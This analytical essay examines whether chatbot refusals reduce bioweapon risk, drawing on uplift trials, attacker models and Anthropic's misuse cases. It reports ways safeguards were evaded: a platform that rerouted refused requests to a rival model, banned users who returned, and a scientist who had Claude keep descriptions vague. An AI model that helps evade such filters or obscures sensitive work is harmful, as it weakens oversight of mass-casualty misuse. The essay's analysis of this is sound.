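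Danzig contrasted Aum's chemical and biological programs, saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe but a biologist needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). His team also suspected that the cult had tried to copy a technique from the scientific literature. The evidence is thin, and Bleek thinks the work was almost certainly beyond the cult's abilities. If the suspicion is right, Aum had found a published method but could not use it.

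One could conclude from this history that the extra text a chatbot supplies would add little, since Aum already had money, buildings, scientists and access to journals and still failed completely. The Islamic State's record suggests the same. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* reports that at the group's peak, its chemical and biological weapons programs employed hundreds of people and spent more than $10 million a year, yet there is no record of a biological weapon that it could use.

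But perhaps Aum lacked someone to ask. Its chief biologist had trained in virology and had no practical feel for bacteria, a gap that a knowledgeable adviser might help fill. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse*, a paper quoted in *Propaganda or Science*, suggests that a chatbot could have cleared up a basic misunderstanding that may have held the program back. The paper leaves open whether a search engine would have done as well.

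Bleek's account partly supports both readings. He blames the failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept. But he also thinks the cult would have faced several more obstacles after each one it failed to overcome, so correcting a single mistake would not have been enough. A chatbot would have had to help at nearly every stage, including those where the problems were with manual skill and equipment. The case of one unusual cult in the 1990s doesn't show how much of that kind of skill a person can learn by asking questions.

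### The missing comparison

In 2023 the argument over public information turned to experiments with chatbots. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argued that anyone who wanted to ban powerful open models because of bioterrorism had to show that people couldn't get the same information elsewhere and that a lack of information was a serious obstacle to making a weapon. For atomic bombs, the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. 1a3orn argued that if knowledge accounts for only 0.1 percent of the difficulty of making a bioweapon, a chatbot can't remove more than that.

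(The percentages are only an illustration, and they assume that difficulties add up. If an attacker needs both knowledge and materials, lacking either one is enough to fail, so the value of knowledge depends on whether the attacker has everything else.)

1a3orn then followed up every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some led to statements by Anthropic, which had not released the underlying data. A surprising number of the others led back to one experiment by Esvelt's group. In it, students without graduate training in science used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots gave them relevant information. The experiment had no comparison group using a search engine.

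1a3orn ran a handful of Google searches and concluded that a non-expert could easily find most of the alarming material. This is also weak evidence, because someone who has just read the study knows what to search for, while the students didn't when they started.

Esvelt and colleagues had meanwhile run a second study, with participants whose knowledge of biology ranged from college to graduate level. The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, one with its safeguards removed, and could also search the web. They found several, but not all, of the steps that the researchers considered necessary to obtain a dangerous virus. The researchers had compiled the full list from the internet and scientific papers, so even the steps the participants missed were already published. The study had no group that used only the internet, so it can't show whether the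 chatbot helped.

One of the study's authors, speaking personally, conceded in a reply to 1a3orn that a comparison with Google would have made the work more rigorous, and that the results did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But the author thought 1a3orn had misunderstood why people use chatbots. In the author's view, chatbots act as inexpensive experts who can explain difficult ideas and answer the questions that a newcomer to a laboratory would ask a senior graduate student. The author also asked whether anyone confident that chatbots wouldn't help with bioweapons would bet that they would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years.

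This defense concedes that the facts are public and relies on the chatbot's ability to find, explain and combine them. In reply, 1a3orn estimated that more than 80 percent of the relevant laboratory questions could be phrased innocently, and argued that a closed model with safeguards would answer those too. On this argument, a chatbot that tutors people in making plagues would be hardly more useful for that purpose than one that tutors them in biotechnology.

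That reply is a bigger problem for the filters than the point about textbooks, because it leads back to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about general biology questions. A filter is worth having only if it can detect help that goes beyond what the same person could get from public sources and is still distinctive enough to recognize. In 2023 neither side could say how much help of that kind chatbots gave, because neither had a trial comparing chatbot users with people who had only the internet.

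## What controlled trials show a chatbot adds

Researchers have since run that comparison many times, in what they call uplift trials. The trials test the claim that a chatbot is more useful than published facts alone because it selects and combines them and helps users work out why an experiment failed. If so, chatbot users should do better than people with a search engine, even though both groups can reach the same papers.

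In some trials participants write a plan, in others they answer difficult questions, and in a few they work in a laboratory, but none of the trials covers a whole attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies.

### Plans on paper

The first trials were small, and most found that a chatbot added little. An Amazon paper, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), lists the main ones (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

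| Trial | Participants | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Unnamed models from summer 2023 | No significant difference (P = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | GPT-4 | Mild uplift at most, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Claude 3, with and without refusal training | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic planning trials, 2025 | 8 to 10 people per group | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2.53-fold uplift with Opus 4, 1.70-fold with Sonnet 4 |
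| Anthropic laboratory pilot, 2025 | 8 people | A version of Claude | No evidence of uplift |

RAND, an American think tank, had teams plan biological attacks, and experts judged whether the plans would work. The P value of 0.64 means that if the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one RAND found about 64 percent of the time. OpenAI saw a mild benefit, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for measuring several outcomes, which makes a false alarm more likely. Neither result proves that the chatbots were useless, since a study the size of RAND's, with 15 teams, could easily miss a moderate effect. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are several generations old.

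Anthropic's 2025 planning trials were the first in the table to show a clear gain. The company put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards partly because of these results, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). But each group had ten people or fewer, so one or two unusually able participants could have changed the ratio substantially.

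Amazon's own trial was much larger. Its biology section had 139 participants, each of whom had taken at least one college course in a relevant subject but had not finished a degree in it. Some spent six hours planning an attack with an unreleased model, and the rest used a search engine. On a second day, one of the search-engine groups spent four hours revising its plans with the model. Experts then scored all the plans without knowing which had been made or revised using the model.

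Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both the plans written from scratch and the revised ones. The results for the biology plans did not meet that standard, and biology caused the least concern of the four kinds of weapon. The results for the radiological plans did meet it, so the method could detect an effect.

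Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19 percent of the biology cases, yet the plans were not materially better. A chatbot can evidently explain something well to a person who then gets little use out of it. However, the strict standard would have hidden a smaller gain. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are only expert guesses about what would have worked.

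### In the laboratory

Researchers can't test tacit knowledge from plans alone. They have to put novices in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive, so the first trials were very small. Anthropic's pilot had eight people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never done laboratory biology. Their task, a common one, was to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

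Three of the five chatbot users succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five people in the internet group. If the chatbot made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five chatbot users had succeeded. The paper's results for the internet group are inconsistent, with a reported total of three successes but descriptions of only two. Experts gave hints to anyone who got stuck, so the success rates are probably higher than novices would achieve alone.

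The pilot was more informative about how chatbots fail. In early sessions, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, but it often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. o1 didn't have that problem, but its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down.

The research group Active Site then ran a trial fifteen times as large, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organizers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate so that the work could not produce anything dangerous.

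All 153 participants had a four-hour lesson in using chatbots and were then randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what a chatbot could add without that safeguard.

Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find out which procedures to use, learn how the equipment worked, and choose materials from an inventory that included items they didn't need. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

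The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The chatbots made no detectable difference, with four of the 77 chatbot users (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 internet users (6.6 percent) completing all three.

This is the critics' best evidence for a small d, but it is weaker than the two percentages make it seem, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the chatbot group would succeed. In a companion study, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 percent and 27 percent. Both predictions overestimated the novices as well as the chatbots. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a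 tripling.

The chatbots seemed more useful for the intermediate work than for the final result. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of chatbot users succeeded, against 55.3 percent of internet users, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7 percent against 62.5 percent, and statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on all but one, the last step in assembling DNA.

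Because these results were sparse, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that a chatbot user would be 1.42 times as likely as an internet user to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest disadvantage to a large benefit. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The chatbots most likely gave a modest gain, and a fivefold or tenfold gain looks very improbable for those models and users.

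By the end, chatbot users thought the models had helped them less than they had said in the second week, while internet users had grown more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. In the DNA task, chatbot users asked for their first materials sooner but asked for the right ones no sooner, because the models often gave wrong answers. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells.

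Success in the trial was easier in some ways than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous process. It was harder in other ways, because participants were not allowed to study at home and had only eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, helped pay for the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over the design.

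### Questions on a computer

Models do far better on written tests, which is largely why developers are worried. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and test takers must pick every correct one, so partial knowledge earns little. Expert virologists scored about 22 percent, even with the internet. In 2025 the leading model did better than 94 percent of them, although the experts were given questions from their own specialties.

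A high score shows that a model can answer questions written by experts, but not that a novice could get the same answers out of it. Zhang and colleagues, at the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested whether novices could, using 57 participants and eight sets of biology problems. Ten people, mostly from subjects like English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months and alternated between having chatbots and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds and usually did one long coding or design task each, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

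Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent with chatbots, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies as the headline result implies. It compares the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The effect is still large, and the study measured it far more precisely than any of the laboratory trials measured theirs.

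On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet and 27.7 percent with chatbots, while experts scored 22.2 percent. On a similar test about human pathogens, chatbots raised the novices' score from 10.4 to 41.3 percent, compared with 31 percent for experts. Experts still outscored novices in molecular biology, 32.5 percent to 25.3. The experts might have scored higher with equal time, since they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half.

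In written work, at least, novices would often have done better by copying the chatbot's answer. On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2 percent, about twice as much as the novices using them. Participants checked answers, compared models and sometimes rejected a correct answer.

One of the eight problem sets suggests where the benefit may come from. In a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper the task depended on. The internet group scored 58.2 percent and the chatbot group 53.4 percent, a difference that was not significant. If a chatbot helps mainly by finding the right source, its advantage should disappear once everyone has that source, as it did here. This fits the defenders' claim that selection matters, but it also suggests that someone who already knows which paper to read may gain little. The evidence is weak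 because only about 15 people did the task and the organizers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The study is also widely cited for its finding that 89.6 percent of chatbot users had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. That number deserves more caution than the accuracy results. Zhang and colleagues used AI models and other software to search participants' written comments, rather than asking everyone to rate the safeguards. The 89.6 percent are those whose comments gave no sign of trouble, which would include anyone who never set off a safeguard or didn't bother to mention it. The percentages also fit a total of 77 cases better than the 57 people in the study. The same analysis recorded "LLM refusal" for 22 percent of the group without chatbots, which suggests that the method was very noisy.

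Most of the questions were about general laboratory technique, much of which a filter is supposed to allow. When Zhang and colleagues gave the long virology task to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the requests, so the safeguards in at least some models did react to the most sensitive material. The study shows convincingly that novices could get useful biology from the chatbots of 2025, but it is much weaker evidence of how those chatbots would have treated an open attempt to make a weapon.

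### Why the results differ

The two big studies used largely the same models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, so better models can't explain the gap between their results. The work, however, was different. In the computer study, participants could finish a task by pasting in a correct answer, even if they didn't understand it. In the laboratory study, participants with a correct answer still had to keep the cells alive, notice when they looked unhealthy and repeat the procedure without contaminating anything.

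Mistakes also have larger consequences in the laboratory than on a test, where a wrong answer affects only one question. A wrong choice of material can waste days, and a novice may not realize which step caused the failure. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A beginner facing a dish of dying cells may not know which details matter. That could explain why a model that beats virologists at troubleshooting on a written test is much less helpful to someone who can't describe the problem.

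The two studies also measured success differently. Completing the core workflow required success at three difficult tasks in a row, so a chatbot could help with the first without changing the final count. The computer study gave credit for each question separately. If Hong and colleagues had reported only the 22 intermediate steps, their results would have looked much more like Zhang and colleagues', though with smaller differences.

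Critics can reasonably take the laboratory results as evidence that tacit knowledge matters, but one finding suggests otherwise. People are supposed to need a mentor to learn to grow cells, yet more than half of the internet group learned it from websites and videos, without a teacher or AI. Hong and colleagues had not expected so many to succeed. People seem to have failed the harder tasks at least partly because they couldn't work out the right design and materials, a lack of knowledge that better models might fix.

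### Trials with newer models

All the laboratory results concern models from 2025 or earlier. Participants in the Active Site trial mostly used models available in June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in the fifth week. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a good estimate of the worst that leading models could do. By late 2026, developers had released several newer generations of models.

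Evidence about those generations comes mainly from system cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, covers expert red-teaming and two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, gives some of the results. In the virology trial, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol without such errors. In the catastrophic scenarios trial, experts judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

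The fall from 6.6 errors with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview suggests progress, but participants using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so the trial may be too noisy to show a trend across the three models. It also compares Claude models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them adds to what people could do with the internet alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos Preview scored 57.4 percent, up from 48.3 for Opus 4.6 and more than twice the expert score. Its written knowledge had clearly improved, but its users still could not produce a protocol free of serious mistakes.

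Anthropic's later evaluations test whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work, rather than whether it can help novices. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the company's chemical and biological tests, Anthropic made this change because it already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. The reviewers want Anthropic to run larger trials with human participants and to have outsiders assess the risk independently.

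This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, because a company that waited for proof might get it too late. But once a developer assumes that its model helps novices, it has less reason to pay for a large trial to measure how much, and it may be overestimating or underestimating the help.

Some developers now compare their models with other chatbots instead of the internet. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices used one of two open-weight models, Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Results with the two models did not differ significantly. Reflection wanted to show that releasing Beam would not add to the risk from models already in circulation. The comparison addresses substitution, the s in the formula, but doesn't measure how much either model adds to a search engine. The trial is also too small to show that the two models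 are equally helpful.

### What the trials imply for d

An uplift trial usually reports a ratio, but d is an absolute difference, so the same result can imply very different values of d for different people. If a novice with only the internet has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack, and the 1.42-fold gain applies to the attack as a whole, the chatbot raises that chance to 1.42 in 10,000, so d is about 0.00004. At the top of the interval, 2.62, d is about 0.00016. For a trained scientist who starts with a 5 percent chance, a 1.42-fold gain makes d 0.021, 500 times as large as the novice's.

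(The starting chances are invented, and the ratio may not carry over to a real attack. Gains at several stages could multiply, or one stage at which the chatbot was no help could cancel them all.)

The laboratory evidence on novices gives the critics considerable support. Righetti, who also co-wrote the Active Site paper, had imagined AI enabling another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the trial, the 95 percent interval for the chatbot's effect on the completion rate for the core workflow ran from a drop of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. The models of mid-2025 probably fell short of Righetti's scenario, even though participants worked with a harmless virus in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. But the data are also consistent with a gain of a few percentage points, which would mean many more people in a large population.

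For trained scientists, d remains largely unknown. The Active Site and Amazon trials deliberately excluded them. The computer study may be a better guide for this group than the laboratory one, because trained scientists already have the manual skill that the novices lacked. If virologists can answer only 22 percent of a set of questions and a model now answers 57 percent, the model can give them useful information. Experts are also better placed to recognize a wrong answer. But no large published trial has measured how much a chatbot helps trained scientists in the laboratory, and a small ratio would matter most for them.

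The trials compare having a chatbot with not having one, whereas a filter removes only part of the chatbot's help. As 1a3orn argued, a guarded model would still answer most ordinary laboratory questions, so it would probably have provided much of whatever gain the Active Site participants got. For every group, the true d for a filter is therefore likely to be smaller than the uplift trials suggest, unless the filter blocks the part of the help that an attacker can't do without.

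Measuring what the safeguards withhold would take a trial with three groups, one using an unguarded model, one using the same model with its safeguards, and one using only the internet. Anthropic's 2024 trial had three groups and used Claude 3 both with and without refusal training, but its 30 participants were too few to distinguish the groups' results, and the model was much weaker than current ones. Developers could now readily repeat the trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same underlying model with different levels of protection. Researchers could give Fable to one group of biologists and Mythos to another, set both groups the same safe laboratory task in a restricted area of biology, and compare their results to measure what the filter withholds.

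## Do refusals stop only people who would fail anyway?

Some critics would say that nobody needs to run such a trial, because a refusal can't matter to any attacker, whatever the filter withholds. Their argument is a dilemma with two premises:

1. Anyone a refusal can stop lacks the skill to carry out an attack.
2. Anyone with the skill to carry out an attack doesn't need a chatbot.

If both are true, d is zero for everyone, and even a perfect filter would prevent nothing.

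The first premise conflates the skill of getting around a filter, which takes persistence and some feel for how chatbots respond, with the skill of growing a virus, which takes laboratory practice. A virologist may be bad at getting around filters, so a refusal can stop someone who has the biological skill. Some beginners have that skill too. In the Active Site trial, nine of the 153 novices completed all three core tasks, though they worked in a ready-made laboratory.

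The second premise depends on the word "need." A person who could succeed alone may still be more likely to succeed with help, and d measures that difference. Gustavo Palacios, the Mount Sinai virologist who compared a virus to a Swiss watch, accepts something close to the first premise but not the second, because he worries about experienced people using AI.

Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert with experience in a high-security American laboratory, told The New York Times that a major problem for experienced people is "not necessarily making the virus but turning it into a weapon." He thought chats about logistics could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The dilemma leaves out the possibility that someone is an expert at one part of the work and close to a beginner at another.

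### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modeled an attack as a chain of N steps, all of which an attacker has to pass. (Nelson is the researcher who later compared chatbot safeguards to a flimsy fence.) They gave each attacker a level of "power," which covers skill and resources, and assumed that powerful attackers are far rarer than weak ones. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for the weakest attackers, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near one. If S(x) is the chance that an attacker of power x passes one step, and n(x) is the number of such attackers, then:

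expected successes at power x = n(x) × S(x)^N

When an attack requires many steps, a low chance of success at each one makes overall success very unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 weak attackers each have a 30 percent chance at each step and ten strong attackers each have a 90 percent chance. Over ten steps, the expected number of successes is 0.06 for the weak group and 3.5 for the strong group. Over five steps, it is 24 for the weak group and six for the strong group.

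Sandberg and Nelson concluded that a biological attack would most likely come from a powerful attacker, even though weak attackers are much more numerous. They also concluded that weak attackers can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps in an attack falls. A chatbot that did a whole step for its user would in effect remove that step, and a filter that withheld the help would restore it. Critics who rely on the premise that the likeliest attacker is powerful are therefore assuming that an attack will still take many steps.

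Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly determines who succeeds. Help with easy steps changes little.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, takes that result much further. He argues that a new organism's spread depends mostly on the environment, so its designer can't calculate it and has to test it under realistic conditions. He puts this step at tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. Only a large, well-funded program that deliberately sought to do harm could manage it, so he would rather have intelligence agencies look for such programs than restrict access to biotechnology for everyone. (He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says located most of the danger in weak attackers. Their main result was closer to the opposite.)

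If Montague is right, refusing to help individuals does almost nothing to prevent a global catastrophe caused by a new organism. But he offers no measurements to support his multiples, and his argument is much weaker for known diseases, because nobody has to test whether they spread. Montague thinks a known disease would be easier to contain because doctors would recognize it and might already have vaccines. That would limit deaths but might not prevent an epidemic.

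### People with part of the skill

Kuhn's biologist is strong at some steps and weak at others, which a single scale of power can't represent. Such people may gain the most from a chatbot. In an attack with only four steps, again with invented numbers, a novice with a 10 percent chance at each step has a 0.01 percent chance overall (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A partly trained person with a 90 percent chance at three steps and a 10 percent chance at the fourth has a 7.3 percent chance overall. A specialist with a 90 percent chance at all four has a 66 percent chance overall.

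If a chatbot raises the chance of success at one weak step from 10 to 50 percent, the novice and the partly trained person both become five times as likely to succeed overall. But the novice's overall chance rises by only 0.04 percentage points, while the partly trained person's rises by 29. The specialist has no weak step, so the chatbot can only improve a strong one. Raising that step from 90 to 95 percent, for example, would add 3.6 points to the specialist's overall chance.

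The table shows the results of putting these chances into the formula for attacks averted. As before, half of all attempts rely on a guarded model (u = 0.5), and more skilled people are better at getting past the filter or finding a substitute.

| Group | Attempts per year | Chance without help | Chance with help | Share blocked (b) | Share with a substitute (s) | Attacks averted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
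| Novices | 94 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.010 |
| Partly trained | 4 | 7.3% | 36.5% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.117 |
| Specialists | 2 | 65.6% | 69.3% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.002 |

About 90 percent of the filter's benefit comes from stopping the four partly trained people, who are neither the largest group nor the most skilled. The totals are far too high to be realistic, so only the proportions matter. Without a filter, specialists would carry out about 60 percent of the successful attacks, yet they account for less than 2 percent of the attacks the filter prevents. Specialists can therefore be the greatest danger even if most of the attacks a filter prevents would have come from other people.

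The example works only if the chatbot can supply what the partly trained person lacks. If that is manual skill, written advice may barely help. If the advice raised the chance of success at the weak step only from 10 to 11 percent, the person's overall chance would rise from 7.3 to 8.0 percent. The dilemma would then be nearly right, because the filter would avert 0.003 attacks a year in this group instead of 0.117.

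Righetti's estimates, described earlier, follow a similar pattern. They cover about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. In the scenario where AI coaches people in both laboratory work and planning, the share able to make a virus rises from 20 to 40 percent of the doctorate holders, from 1 to 11 percent of the graduates, and from 0.1 to 1 percent of everyone else. Righetti also assumes that capable people without doctorates would try twice as often. Multiplying the central estimates attributes roughly 70 percent of the added risk to the graduates, although this shortcut doesn't exactly match the totals from Righetti's simulations.

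Righetti's scenario assumes the large gain for graduates, so it isn't evidence that chatbots provide one. Still, the calculation shows why a middle group can dominate. The graduates outnumber the group with doctorates by more than a hundred to one, and they have much more relevant training than the general public.

Someone attempting misuse could have partial training, such as a chemist who has never grown cells or a virologist who knows nothing about logistics. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat have accused a physician of trying to extract the poison ricin after consulting ChatGPT, according to the Times.

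### Whether experts should come first

Many specialists think the debate pays too much attention to novices. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about sophisticated attackers, and the article gives the example of a disgruntled virology postdoc. Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have complained that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model." Mauroni writes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* that the two want more attention paid to states and terrorist groups.

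One argument for putting experts first is that they benefit sooner when a model improves at biology, because they already know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. Transformer reports that in tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgment. On this view, by the time a trial shows novices succeeding, the same models will have been helping trained people for some time. A developer that waited for that result before adding safeguards would be too late to keep its models from helping the people who worried Palacios.

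The other part is that trained people ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological program, and that the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans, to a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory. An expert's attempt is also more likely to succeed than a novice's, and would probably kill more people if it did.

The main reason to keep worrying about everyone else is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder with a virus, there would be 200 such people in Righetti's largest group and 20 among the science graduates, but probably none among the 150,000 people with doctorates. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that people who have the skills don't necessarily want to use them. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare.

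*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the future risk to the larger number of people with few resources. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology is out of reach, and that many people would be motivated to use it if AI made it widely available. The post therefore favors better AI safeguards along with DNA screening. National security experts seem to have a similar view. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 of them, respondents saw lower barriers for less skilled attackers and states as AI's chief threat (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

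The argument about timing seems sound, but it doesn't make a filter effective against experts, who need much of the same information for legitimate work and can disguise a request as routine research. If experts are the main concern, a filter designed around novices targets the wrong people, and checking who the user is may be more useful than judging each question.

### Five cases involving working scientists

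The best public evidence that skilled people use chatbots for sensitive biology comes from five cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The scientists used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and some hid their identities or the nature of their work. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders can't check its account.

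One case began when the classifier blocked a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, covert access to American models. Its developer had built its own fallback, which sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

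Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit the project's research papers. Common Dreams, drawing on NBC News, reported that Anthropic had blocked all the researchers' attempts, which is true only of the original grant requests.

Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to its weakest ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that a stronger model would have contributed substantially more.

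In the remaining cases, the classifier allowed most or all of the work. A customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen such a virus. Two other scientists in state-supported programs worked on toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. One told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague in progress reports.

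These cases count against both premises. The classifier stopped professional virologists, at least for a while, so refusals don't affect only the unskilled. Trained scientists also went to considerable trouble to use Claude, so they presumably found it useful. But they may have wanted it for the same reasons as any scientist, such as saving an hour on a grant application, which is valuable but is little evidence of whether an experiment will succeed. The mosquito-borne virus project continued after the refusals, which is unsurprising because the scientists had a laboratory, colleagues and a rival model.

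Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the five was building a weapon or intended harm. It points out that even the scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat program employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic also thinks that someone who openly asks for help with an attack is probably not very sophisticated, so the absence of a stated motive doesn't prove that a user's intent is harmful or harmless.

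The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. It described most of them as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable potential for misuse. A news story carried by KEYT, a California television station, described all 35 as potentially concerning, without making that distinction. The search covered only state-linked institutions, so it can't show how often partly trained individuals seek help on their own.

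### How critics read the cases

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, took the cases as proof that voluntary safeguards are not enough. "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," he wrote, according to Common Dreams. He wants Congress to ban such uses of AI. His complaint about relying on companies' goodwill doesn't depend on whether these scientists were making weapons, but his wording suggests that Anthropic found they were, which it did not.

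Much of the work in this episode got past the filters, and Anthropic banned the accounts afterward, so the investigators did more to stop it than the classifier did. Gounder's subtitle gives the filters too much credit by describing the episode as five "concerning chats" that Anthropic voluntarily blocked.

Critics who think filters are theater could find plenty of support in the same document. The people Anthropic worried about returned after being banned, sent refused requests elsewhere, or asked for things the classifier was never meant to block. Anthropic says it designed that classifier mainly to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, and novices are the group that, according to the dilemma, would fail anyway. But none of the five cases involved the more heavily guarded Fable models, so they don't test the company's strictest filters.

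Anthropic concedes much of this. It writes that a classifier can't both allow beneficial work and prevent harm in highly technical fields where it can't reliably detect the user's intent. It proposes keeping filters for the most dangerous material and offering the most advanced biological help only through trusted access. Trusted access could stop a skilled outsider whose questions look innocent, but it would be much less useful against a disgruntled postdoc at an approved laboratory.

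## Documented dangerous queries and the "publicly available information" defense

Anthropic chose to publish those five cases. Police, journalists and a plaintiff have revealed others. In some of them, the developer has made the same argument as the critics, that the user could have found the same information online.

### The Gujarat ricin case

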